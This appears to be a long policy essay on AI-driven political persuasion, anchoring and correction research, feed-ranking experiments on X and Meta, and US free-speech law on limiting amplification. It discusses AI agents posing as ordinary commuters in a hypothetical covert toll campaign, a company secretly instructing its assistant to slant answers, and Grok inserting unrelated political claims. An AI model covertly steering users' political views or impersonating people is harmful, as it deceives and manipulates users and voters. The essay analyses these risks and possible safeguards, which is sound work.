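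Simon and Altay, in *Don't Panic Yet*, take a similar view of the predictions that generative AI would disrupt elections. They note that even specialists share the worry, citing a large survey of AI researchers in which 79% were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to go on consuming little political news, with or without AI, and public opinion to remain hard to change durably at scale. They see bigger effects on the production of propaganda, because AI helps groups that could not previously afford to make much of it.

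The record so far mostly supports them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the laboratory results but finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside the lab, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches the same conclusion, qualified with "probably", and adds that persuasion is harder to measure than skill at mathematics or hacking. That caution is reasonable, because a 1-point shift would be very hard to detect in election returns, and nobody would know to look for it if the persuasion were hidden.

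A common objection is that AI changes the quality of propaganda as well as the quantity. One reader of the essay on disinformation replied that AI can tailor a message to each recipient and keep the conversation going. The *Science* experiments mainly support the point about conversation. Replacing a written message with a conversation added at least 3 points, while giving the models information about a participant added less than half a point on average. But a conversation requires someone willing to talk, so propagandists still have to find an audience.

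The argument that distribution is the bottleneck is convincing for posts in a feed, but it can be used both for and against reach rules. If distribution is scarce, it is the right thing to regulate. But if scarce attention already stops most AI-written posts from having any effect, a new law has less left to prevent. The case for regulating reach is stronger for the few posts that spread, which Tappin's argument implies account for most of the persuasion, than for the thousands of toll posts that hardly anyone sees. Together, though, those toll posts can still reach many people.

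AI assistants don't fit the argument as well, because their users come to them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest, and data on what people discuss with chatbots give this view some support. In one week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterms, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% involved a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The people who raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

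A widely used assistant can have many conversations about elections even if they are a small share of its total. If an assistant had 20 million American users who each held ten conversations a week, then at the Claude rates about a million of those conversations would concern elections, and in 20,000 the user would ask how to vote. That is nearly as many conversations in a week as Chen and colleagues thought they could get by showing their Meta ad to half the adults in the country, and the assistant's owner would pay nothing to recruit anyone.

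The owner could also try hidden persuasion on everyone. If the field experiment's 1-point estimate were accurate, that would be 200,000 of the 20 million users. But the true effect could be zero, and a company would risk being caught. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users soon noticed. Velez and colleagues' hidden instruction was much subtler, but their participants still rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. That might deter a company that depends on subscribers, but it would matter less to a government. Nyhan and colleagues warn that states that control AI development may build their own narratives into it.

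So distribution remains the main obstacle for someone who has to find an audience. The companies that run the leading assistants have largely overcome it. They are limited instead by how rarely users bring up politics and how users react to being steered.

### What a rule on feeds can cover

A rule on feeds would cover the toll campaign's posts and could also cover some uses of chatbots. Chen and colleagues found people to talk to by buying ads on Meta, and a cap on paid placements would have limited how many they could find. Users of X can also bring Grok into a public argument, where its reply appears as a post and the platform's ranking affects who sees it.

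Text messages are a harder case because no feed ranks them. Hackenburg and Wagner's team cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. To start these conversations, the sender still has to contact people who did not ask to hear from it. A law could limit the number of unsolicited first messages from each sender. Officials could enforce the limit without reading the messages, but they would need to know which phone numbers or accounts belong to the same sender.

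In a private chat that the user starts, there is no third-party amplification to limit. Suppose a commuter asks an assistant whether the bridge toll is worth paying, and the company has instructed its model to oppose tolls. The company writes and delivers the answer at the commuter's request, and nobody else amplifies it. A million commuters could get the same slanted answer, but each message would reach only one person.

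The experiments suggest one way to make a chatbot less persuasive without judging the views it expresses. Holding the AI to the debaters' speed and length cut its effect by about 4 points, so a law could impose similar limits on every assistant. But such a law would make people wait a minute and a half for 50 words of help with a recipe or a tax form. Limiting it to political conversations would spare those users but make the law depend on content.

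Velez and colleagues propose independent audits instead. An auditor would put the same questions to an assistant at regular intervals and check whether its answers had become more political. This could catch a company that changed the assistant's instructions, because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in the text. It would work less well if the slant varied from user to user, or if the model had been slanted from the start, with no earlier version to compare. An auditor would also have to read the answers and decide what counts as a slant, the kind of judgment reach rules are supposed to avoid.

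## Does the first message people see anchor what they believe?

A platform can limit a post's reach before or after it spreads. Waiting is safer, because by then someone may know who is behind the post and whether it is true. But waiting achieves little if the first message people see on a subject settles what they believe about it. Psychologists call the influence of first information "anchoring". People also use the term loosely, for effects that have little to do with which information came first.

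### Five effects that look alike

| Effect | What happens | In the toll campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical anchoring | A number people see first pulls their own estimates toward it | Commuters who first read "$3,000 a year" guess a higher yearly cost than those who first read "$300" |
| Primacy | People remember early information better and give it more weight | The first post someone reads about the toll counts for more than the tenth |
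| Belief through repetition | A claim seems truer because it is familiar | People who have seen an invented figure five times start to believe it |
| Continued influence | A claim goes on affecting people's judgment after a clear correction | People learn that a story about a bankrupt shop was false but still think the toll ruins shops |
| Lasting follows | People keep getting posts from accounts they followed earlier | A commuter follows a recommended account in March and still sees its posts in November |

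Only numerical anchoring and primacy require a message to come first. The opposite of primacy is recency, in which the latest information counts most. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence for both. People forming an impression of a stranger tend to give early information more weight, but when people in one experiment read about several possible causes of an event, the more recent cause usually had more influence. The effect of repetition doesn't depend on order, although *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) notes that even one exposure to a false headline makes it seem truer.

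A reach rule would have to treat these effects differently. Slowing a post's spread in its first hour might weaken primacy, while countering repetition would require limiting how often one person sees a claim. A limit on recommendations would not affect posts from accounts that someone already follows.

### AI summaries at the top of the page

A search engine's AI summary usually appears at the top of the page, so it is a good place to look for anchoring. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, either at the top or in the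 middle of the page. The researchers had told the model to cover only the benefits or only the harms, and it used only the results on the page, so the summary was a one-sided selection that added no new information.

That was enough to change attitudes. On a six-point scale, a summary of the benefits raised people's opinion of the product or practice by 0.38 points compared with no summary, and a summary of the harms lowered it by 0.40. People's intentions and policy support also moved toward the summary's stance, but mostly because of the harm summaries. The benefit summaries alone had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

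The summary's placement mattered much less than whether people saw one at all. A summary at the top changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but the difference was not significant for intentions or policy support. Even for attitudes, placement explained about 0.4% of the variation between people, compared with about 5% for seeing a summary.

The effect of placement looks larger when compared with the effect of the summary itself. Judging by the reported averages, a harm summary lowered attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top of the page and 0.27 in the middle. The figures for benefit summaries are about 0.45 and 0.30, a gap that could be due to chance. A rule that moved AI summaries down the page might therefore remove a third to a half of their immediate effect on attitudes. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, but a summary halfway down the page is also easier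 to skip.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) controlled more closely what people read and when. They asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants read each product's description and rated it on a five-point scale. They then read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and rated the product again. Finally, they read the other source and gave a third rating. The researchers had edited each of Amazon's real summaries into a positive and a negative version, so the summary and the reviews sometimes disagreed.

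An AI summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points when people read it before the reviews, but by only 0.4 when they read it after. Most of this effect came from negative summaries, which moved ratings by about 1.5 points when they came first, compared with 0.3 for positive ones. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and they moved people roughly twice as far when they contradicted the summary as when they agreed with it. Reviews could therefore move people away from an anchor set by the summary, while a summary that came second did little to change opinions based on reviews.

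These figures measure the change right after each source appeared, not people's final views. Someone who reads a summary and then four reviews that contradict it may lose most of the first impression within a minute. Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. The summary was the stronger influence in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 16%.

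Results from an experiment on products like garbage bags may not apply to politics. Wang and colleagues chose products that people don't have strong personal tastes about, so few participants had an opinion to defend. A commuter who has crossed the bridge for ten years probably has an opinion about the toll. The experiment also showed everyone both sources, whereas people who see an AI summary in real search results are less likely to click on the links below it. And the reviews were persuasive partly because people believed that other customers had written them. "I listen to people over AI," one participant wrote. The toll campaign's agents pose as ordinary commuters, so they would benefit from that trust.

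Xu and colleagues found that their benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew less about the topic, and this finding probably does carry over to politics. If that is generally true, a first message matters more for a toll proposal nobody has heard of than for a presidential candidate voters have known for years.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from an experiment on a real platform. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 4,965 active American users of X in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between a ranked feed, the default, and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. About a quarter of the participants were using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay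 on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest stayed on the feed they already used, as comparison groups.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
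| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

The table gives changes in percentage points compared with people who stayed on their original feed. All the effects of switching on are statistically significant except the one for activist accounts, which falls just short. But the estimates are imprecise. The true effect on priorities, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. None of the effects of switching off is significant. That part of the experiment had about three times as many participants, and its estimates are precise enough to rule out a fall in conservative attitudes as large as the rise from switching on.

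Party identification and hostility toward the other party did not change in either direction. Seven weeks may be too short to change such loyalties, though *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that moving hostile posts up or down people's feeds shifted their feelings about the other party. The changes in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

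Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed more posts by political activists, fewer than half as many by news organizations, and somewhat more conservative content. People who switched the ranked feed on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then have appeared in their chronological feed too. To check this, the researchers collected the posts participants would have seen in a chronological feed. The share from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed, though this comparison uses only a small part of the sample. People who switched the ranked feed off kept following the same accounts as before, so they still saw posts from many of them.

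Anchoring, in the psychological sense, means that people give too much weight to what they learned first. The effect on X is different. People may have weighed every post in the same way, but their follows changed which posts they got. They were probably not seeing the algorithm for the first time either. The ranked feed was the default, so most people on the chronological feed had presumably seen it before they chose to leave.

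The evidence that the effect lasts is also indirect, because no one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the experiment. They adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, but acknowledge that a personality difference, such as a stronger desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, adds in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over a longer period.

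### Why Meta's experiment found nothing

An earlier and better-known experiment suggested that feed ranking doesn't affect political attitudes. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Related Facebook experiments that reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources didn't change attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

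All of these experiments took something away from people whose feeds the algorithm had already been ranking. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they did this on X. If ranking works by changing whom people follow, an experiment that begins after they have followed those accounts will miss most of the effect. The Meta result is therefore good evidence that switching ranking off has little short-run effect on established users, but weak evidence that ranking never affected them.

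X is also more political than Facebook, and its owner's preferences may affect its ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the further possibility that ranking changes what people write, which the Meta experiment could not test. If authors learn that angry posts do well, everyone sees angrier posts, including people in an experiment's chronological group.

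People can undo their follows, however. In *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, researchers paid Twitter users to unfollow highly partisan influencers. Their feelings toward the other party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. This fits Gauthier and colleagues' explanation and suggests that a late remedy can work if it changes whom people follow. But few users are likely to unfollow these influencers without being paid.

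### How long corrections last

Limits on early spread are less necessary if corrections can repair the damage. Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, ran two experiments with 6,983 people and found that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effect largely faded within two weeks. One of the experiments corrected a misleading claim about Donald Trump's plans for Medicare and another about Kamala Harris's position on police funding. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, the effect weakened after about five to seven days, but brief reminders to think about accuracy helped it last up to two weeks.

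The effect of the original message fades too, and how fast it fades depends on the message's form. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) reports experiments in which the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs shrank by 73% in a day, while that of a story shrank by 32%. If each had moved opinion by 10 points, 2.7 points of the statistic's effect would remain the next day, compared with 6.8 points of the story's. A campaign that tells stories about struggling commuters would therefore have an advantage over a transport department that replies with traffic figures.

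Stories also seem to survive correction better. In *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), 1,500 people estimated what share of analysts had rated each fictional company positively. They started from an expected share of 50% and then saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad. For half the companies, the verdict came with a short story about, for example, the company's excellent leadership. Participants made an estimate and then learned whether the verdict was about that company or a different one.

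If what people had seen was about a different company, it was irrelevant, and a rational person would return to 50%. People who had seen only the verdict ended up 1.3 percentage points away, in the verdict's direction. Those who had also read or watched a story ended up 4.2 points away. The gap was about as large in a version where people knew before seeing the story that it was irrelevant. About a third of the average effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

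The researchers found small shifts in beliefs about fictional companies and measured them immediately, so the experiment does not show how long the shifts last. The "statistic" was also only one analyst's opinion. Goncalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) found that people adjust their beliefs too little after retractions even when the information is purely statistical, so numbers are not always as easy to discard as Musolff and colleagues' results suggest.

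Musolff and colleagues think that a vivid story makes people imagine the company, and that this picture stays after the facts are gone. The finding that neutral stories had no significant lasting effect supports this. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) instead propose that the effect comes from the further conclusions people draw from a report, such as about the character of someone it accuses of fraud. On either account, a reply that only withdraws the facts does not remove the whole effect. In ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026), Zimmermann suggests answering false stories with equally emotional true ones.

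### Does a limit have to come first?

Part of the case for acting early doesn't depend on whether first impressions are special, because removing a post can't undo the views it already has. Suppose a false story that the toll drove a shop out of business would reach 50,000 people in a day. A limit of 5,000 viewers would prevent 45,000 views, while a moderator who removes the story after 40,000 people have seen it would prevent only 10,000.

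The case for limiting reach early is stronger because a false story can keep influencing people after they read a correction. Suppose the platform sends a correction to all 40,000 viewers and they all read it. If the story still moves each of them by 4.2 points, as in Musolff and colleagues' experiment, the total is 168,000 points of opinion. With the early limit and no correction, the 5,000 viewers would each have to move by more than 33 points to match that. The figures are only illustrative, but even a correction that everyone reads is a poor substitute for stopping a false story early.

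An early limit has to apply before anyone can know whether a post is false, so it would also stop a bridge inspector's warning about a snapped cable at 5,000 viewers. Exempting urgent or accurate posts would mean checking them first, which takes time and requires someone to judge their content. A delay of an hour or two would harm true posts less than a permanent cap would, but it would also do less to stop a campaign whose organizers are willing to wait.

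Warnings also work better after a headline than before it. Brashier and colleagues showed 2,683 people true and false headlines, some with a "true" or "false" tag before, during or after each one. A week later, people who had seen the tags afterward made 25.3% fewer mistakes about the headlines than people who had seen none. Tags shown with the headline reduced mistakes by 8.6%, and tags shown beforehand had no consistent effect. People may remember a correction better if they have already formed an opinion that it contradicts.

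The order in which a correction presents the false claim and the true one seems to matter little. Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared the two orders in four experiments and found few differences. They conclude that fact-checkers should worry more about getting corrections to the people most likely to hold the false belief. A platform is well placed to do this because it knows who saw the original post. This would happen after people had seen the post, and would increase the correction's reach instead of limiting the post's. Someone would still have to decide which posts deserve a correction.

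Opt-outs from ranked feeds look weaker, because experiments on X and Meta's platforms suggest that established users who switch to a chronological feed will not change their political views much over the following weeks, though they may prefer it for other reasons. A legislature that wants to undo the effects of past recommendations would probably achieve more by requiring platforms to show users which accounts they followed through the ranked feed and offer to unfollow them.

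Follows also create a problem for rules that apply only near an election, as many deepfake laws do and a reach rule might. The toll campaign could spend the spring getting its accounts recommended to strangers, then post to its new followers in the fall, when it no longer needed recommendations. Because persuasion fades within months, the campaign would have to reach the same people repeatedly, but it could do that easily once they followed its accounts. A limit on recommendations that began 60 days before the vote would miss the period when it could help most. This assumes that AI-run accounts can attract and keep followers as real activists do, which the X experiment didn't test.

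The best time to limit recommendations might be when someone has just joined a platform and doesn't follow anyone yet. A law could require a chronological feed by default for the first few months. But Gauthier and colleagues studied only active users, so their results don't show how the algorithm would affect new users, as Díaz Catalán told Science Media Centre Spain. A new user's chronological feed would also be empty, so the platform would have to recommend some accounts to fill it.

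## Does free-speech law separate amplifying from speaking?

A law that slowed posts before anyone had checked them would soon face a challenge in court. Its defenders would probably say that it limits amplification and leaves speech alone. Their argument would run roughly like this:

1. A right to speak does not include a right to an audience that other people supply.
2. Amplification changes a message's volume, not what the message says.
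3. A limit on volume is content-neutral.
4. Courts should therefore apply intermediate scrutiny to limits on amplification, and many laws survive that test.

The US Supreme Court has accepted much of this reasoning in cases about loudspeakers, but its rulings on campaign spending, cable television and the sale of data weigh against it.

### Is there a right to an audience?

No private person or company owes a speaker an audience, so a platform can decline to recommend a post. The conservative commentator Dennis Prager sued YouTube for demonetizing and otherwise disfavoring his videos. A federal appeals court rejected his First Amendment claim because YouTube is not part of the government, according to Keller's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

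In *Amplified Speech* (*Cardozo Law Review*, 2021), Miller defends the first premise more ambitiously by asking what speakers gain from a larger audience. Speaking helps people work out what they believe, and recognition from others gives them the self-respect to act on it. Both require listeners, but not many. Miller suggests that a hundred strangers on the streets of New York would challenge someone's views about as well as half a million. Nobody can answer 10,000 replies, and a few supporters do more for a person's self-respect than fame does.

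People also have an interest in speaking to take part in politics, but that interest cannot give each citizen a right to reach millions, because there is not enough attention for everyone to have an audience that large. Miller concludes that beyond some audience size, the main reason to protect amplification is that it informs the public, so a legislature may limit it when it crowds out other views. Miller's rough threshold for a national audience is a few million people. The toll campaign's most popular post had 50,000 viewers, far below that threshold, though Miller would set a lower one for a smaller population.

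The premise is weak because it describes what private parties owe each other. If a platform wants to show a toll post to 50,000 people who would be happy to see it, and a law stops it at 5,000, the government has taken away an audience that the author already had. Keller cites several rulings that treat this as a restriction on speech. In one, the Federal Election Commission had applied a stricter rule to the titles of web pages about candidates than to the text below. A federal appeals court ruled against the commission, noting that the text is "of no use if no one reaches the website". In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, even though they could still speak on other websites.

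Miller acknowledges that current law implies a right to the largest willing audience a speaker can get by private means. *Amplified Speech* argues for changing that law.

### What the loudspeaker cases decided

The idea that amplification is a matter of volume comes from cases about actual noise. In the 1940s, a police officer in Trenton, New Jersey, followed the sound of music to a truck and heard a man named Kovacs talking through its amplifier, apparently about a local labor dispute. A police judge convicted Kovacs under an ordinance against vehicles that emitted "loud and raucous noises" on public streets. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction 5–4 in *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), but the five justices in the majority could not agree on an opinion.

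Justice Stanley Reed, writing for three of the justices, said that free speech includes a chance to win the attention of willing listeners. He added that people can refuse a pamphlet but are "practically helpless" to escape a loudspeaker. A sound truck might reach more people more cheaply, but Reed did not think that gave Kovacs a right to use one when he could still talk, print and hand out leaflets. Justice Felix Frankfurter would leave the matter to legislatures as long as they did not choose which ideas people could express noisily.

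*Kovacs* is less helpful to a reach rule than it first appears. Reed thought the ordinance covered only loud and raucous trucks, while Justice Robert Jackson, who supplied the fifth vote, thought it banned all sound trucks. A platform's lawyers would quote Jackson's statement that each medium is "a law unto itself" and that the Court was dealing only with the sound truck.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) is a stronger precedent. After years of complaints about noise from a bandshell in Central Park, New York City required all performers there to use its sound system and its technician. The Court upheld the rule by six votes to three.

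Under *Ward*, the government may restrict the time, place or manner of speech if the restriction meets three requirements:

- **Neutral justification.** The government must be able to justify the rule without referring to what the speech says. The main question in *Ward* was whether the city had acted because it disagreed with a message. A rule can be neutral even if it happens to affect some speakers more than others. In 2015 the Court added that a law that distinguishes between topics in its text is content-based whatever its purpose.
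- **Narrow tailoring.** The rule must serve a significant government interest that the government would achieve less effectively without it. As intermediate scrutiny generally requires, it may not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
- **Other channels.** Speakers must still have ample ways to communicate the information.

The best support for the view that amplification is only volume is how the Court applied the last requirement, that speakers still have adequate ways to communicate. Rock Against Racism's concerts reportedly reached 50,000 people, and a lower volume might have reduced that number. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion called the possible loss of audience "of no consequence" because the group could still perform and nobody had shown that its remaining ways to communicate were inadequate.

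Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that whoever controls the sound equipment can censor a performance before anyone hears it, with "a single turn of a knob". His objection would apply with some force to a law that let officials adjust a platform's ranking software. It would be weaker against a fixed numerical limit set by statute, because no official would decide whose reach to reduce.

Applying these cases to social media raises a more basic problem. A loudspeaker disturbs someone reading in the meadow whatever it plays. The toll posts make no noise, and people can scroll past them. A legislature would want to limit those posts because it fears they will persuade readers. The city's rule also protected people outside the concert while making sure that everyone on the concert ground could hear, whereas a cap of 5,000 viewers would turn away people who might want to see the post.

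### Is a larger audience more speech?

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Congress's caps on how much candidates, their campaigns and independent supporters could spend on federal elections. The Court reasoned that a spending cap reduces the quantity of expression, including "the size of the audience reached", because almost every way of reaching a mass audience costs money. In a footnote, it compared the caps to letting people drive as far as they like on one tank of gasoline.

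The justices upheld the limits on donations. They reasoned that donating is a symbolic gesture of support, and that donors do not communicate much more by giving more. They also upheld rules requiring campaigns to disclose their donors and spending.

*Buckley* therefore conflicts with the premise that amplification only makes speech louder. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat the spending caps as limits on the time, place or manner of speech. It called them "direct quantity restrictions" on political communication, according to an archived encyclopedia article titled *Buckley v. Valeo*. The Court also rejected the idea that the government may restrict some people's speech to make others relatively louder. It held that the people must control how much debate there is during a campaign.

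This is a problem for a cap on paid placements. If the toll campaign buys ads on Facebook, a limit on how many people may see them is close to a limit on how much the campaign may spend. Applying the cap to a ballot question like the toll, rather than to a candidate's campaign, would not help much, because the Court later struck down a restriction on paying people to gather signatures for ballot initiatives. A law requiring the campaign to disclose how much it spent on ads and who paid for them would be more likely to be upheld.

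A court could distinguish a cap on unpaid recommendations from the limits in *Buckley* because the cap would not restrict the author's spending. But if audience size is part of the quantity of speech, it is hard to see why it should matter whether someone paid for the audience.

Miller argues that the two lines of cases are inconsistent. In *Ward*, the Court said that the volume rule had no effect on the quantity of expression apart from the extent of its amplification, but in *Buckley*, it counted audience size as part of that quantity. A speech to 50,000 people is more speech than the same words spoken to 50 under *Buckley*'s reasoning, but the same amount under *Ward*'s.

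In a 1985 case, Justice William Rehnquist explained why spending limits are unconstitutional by comparing them to letting someone speak in a public hall while "denying him the use of an amplifying system". Four years later, Justice Marshall quoted the comparison in his dissent in *Ward*, where Rehnquist joined the majority.

Miller calls the Court's official position "amplification blindness", because its opinions rarely discuss audience size. In practice, the largest amplifiers get the most protection. Someone who can afford national television advertising is protected by strict scrutiny of any spending cap, while someone with a borrowed sound truck gets only intermediate scrutiny. Miller thinks this is backward. Justice Hugo Black similarly warned in his *Kovacs* dissent that a ban on sound trucks would favor people who owned newspapers and radio stations or could pay to use them.

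Miller proposes that courts review limits on mass amplification under intermediate scrutiny. Such a law would have to be neutral between viewpoints and closely drawn to improve public debate by exposing people to a wide range of views, giving unpopular ideas some route into the mainstream, and bringing opposing sides into contact. Judges are unlikely to adopt this soon. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court overruled a decision that had allowed limits on corporate election spending to prevent the "distorting effects" of wealth. Miller says the proposal protects the diversity of ideas and does not try to match spending to popular support. But it would still let the government restrict some speakers for the good of the debate, and the Court has been hostile to that aim since *Buckley*.

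The cases are consistent if the reason for the limit is what matters. New York was trying to control noise, a side effect of the concert, whereas Congress was trying to control political communication itself. On that reading, *Ward* would be the closer precedent for a rule that stopped automated accounts from overloading a website, and *Buckley* for a rule meant to make a campaign less persuasive.

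### When is a limit on reach neutral?

A cap on political posts alone would be content-based, and under *United States v. Playboy* (2000) it would face strict scrutiny even if the posts stayed online. The case concerned a federal law that required cable operators to scramble sexually explicit channels completely or carry them only at hours when children were unlikely to be watching. The government pointed out that this was not a complete ban, but the Court replied that the difference between burdening speech and banning it is "but a matter of degree", and that content-based burdens get the same strict scrutiny as content-based bans. The law failed because Congress could have relied on a less restrictive measure, such as letting households ask for the channels to be blocked.

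The Court had already applied similar reasoning to a New York law that took the income criminals earned from books about their crimes and set it aside for victims. The law let them publish, but the Court struck it down because it imposed a financial burden based on the books' content. Requiring platforms to demonetize harmful posts would raise the same objection.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) extended the point to the distribution of information. Vermont had restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing which drugs individual doctors prescribed, mainly to keep drug companies from using them in marketing. The state said it was regulating data as a product, but the Court answered that creating and disseminating information generally counts as speech. It applied heightened scrutiny because the law singled out marketing and the companies that did it. Keller quotes the Court as saying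 that the government may no more silence speech "by burdening its utterance" than by censoring it. A state would therefore struggle to defend a reach rule by saying that distribution is only conduct.

None of these cases requires strict scrutiny for a limit that applies equally to every post. But such a limit can still favor some speakers. News often spreads suddenly, so a cap on rapid growth would have slowed the videos of George Floyd's death. Keller also considers a rule that no account may gain more than 10% new followers in a day. An account with a million followers could add 100,000, while an account with 200 could add only 20. One reply is that *Ward* allows a neutral rule to affect some speakers more than others.

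A cap on sharing is harder to defend if legislators justify it by what the posts persuade people to believe, for example by saying that AI-written posts were turning voters against a toll. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court refused to treat campaign spending as conduct, partly because the government's reason for regulating it was that the communication was "itself thought to be harmful". Keller expects users to argue that a supposedly neutral law is a pretext when its sponsors have complained for years about particular kinds of posts.

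### Why liability for amplification becomes a content rule

Instead of setting a limit, a legislature could let people sue platforms for amplifying harmful posts, though Section 230 might block some of those suits. Keller thinks this approach recreates the usual problems of content regulation and adds new ones, even though it seems milder than requiring removal because platforms could still host the posts.

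Even if a law limits amplification only of illegal posts, such as defamatory ones, someone must read each post and decide whether it is illegal. Keller asks why platforms that can do this reliably should only demote illegal posts rather than delete them. Platforms that can't will demote lawful posts by mistake. Ranking software can tolerate many errors when it predicts what people will click on, but it doesn't solve this problem because legal judgments depend on meaning and context. For example, the same clip from a terrorist group can be propaganda in one post and evidence in a news report.

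Platforms also have a reason to err on the side of restriction. To use invented figures, if recommending a lawful post earned a platform 10 cents and recommending an unlawful one cost it $10,000, the platform would lose money on average by recommending any post with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unlawful. Almost every post making a factual accusation against a named person would exceed that. Keller cites research showing that platforms do take down lawful material to avoid legal risk. People also exploit this caution. Ecuador's government, for example, used bogus copyright notices to get US platforms to remove critical reporting and videos of police brutality.

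The Supreme Court recognized the problem in *Smith v. California* (1959), the case of a bookseller convicted for stocking an obscene book. If booksellers were liable for books they had not read, they would stock only those they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books. In Keller's view, *Smith* and *Playboy* together rule out the main legal advantage of targeting amplification. A law that pushes platforms to suppress lawful speech gets the same scrutiny whether they delete the speech or demote it.

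Demotion may be worse than removal in one respect, because authors are less likely to notice it and therefore less likely to appeal. If a post reaches 40 people instead of 4,000, its author may assume that it didn't interest people.

Liability for amplifying *any* unlawful post would go further still. A feed's software ranks every item, so a platform with a ranked feed could be sued over anything its users write. It might turn off ranking or exclude whole subjects. In 2018, when Congress removed platforms' immunity for some claims about prostitution and sex trafficking, Craigslist shut down its personal ads.

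A law against amplifying harmful but legal posts would also require someone to decide what is harmful. Congress would have to create a new category of restricted speech, and a regulator or court would have to settle disputes about it. Keller doubts that any agency could handle the volume. Facebook once took action against 2 billion items in six months, while the Federal Communications Commission had enforced its indecency rules only a handful of times in a decade.

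The best US precedents for such a law come from broadcasting. The Supreme Court let the government penalize a radio station for airing a profane comedy routine that would have been legal in a club, partly because radio can surprise people in their own homes. A recommended post can also surprise people at home. But in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Court refused to extend the special rules for broadcasting to the internet, which Keller considers a very large obstacle.

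### The routes Keller leaves open

Keller sees more promise in laws that don't require anyone to judge posts. One is a circuit breaker, which limits how often or how quickly a platform may show any item. She thinks that it might survive in court, even though it would also limit breaking news, but that it would only address sudden spikes in an item's reach.

She prefers privacy law. A statute could let people decide which records of their behavior a platform may use to rank posts. Someone might exclude anything clicked on late at night, or ask for less political snark and more poetry. An author who lost viewers as a result would have little basis for a First Amendment claim, because those viewers would have chosen not to see such posts. Platforms could still object that the government was interfering with their ranking.

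Competition law could give users a choice of ranking systems. A large platform would have to let other companies build on its posts and data, so that someone could use Facebook with a feed ranked by a church, Vox or Fox News. Each system would then control a smaller audience. Keller thinks this would raise fewer constitutional problems but many practical ones. For instance, a company can't easily build a feed from someone's friends' posts without access to those friends' data.

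Neither approach is designed to stop a covert campaign. Users can't choose to avoid posts from fake commuters if they don't know the commuters are fake. Competing ranking systems might help if some were better at detecting coordinated accounts, but users would have to switch to them. Keller acknowledges that giving people more choice doesn't help legislators who worry mainly about what other people choose to read.

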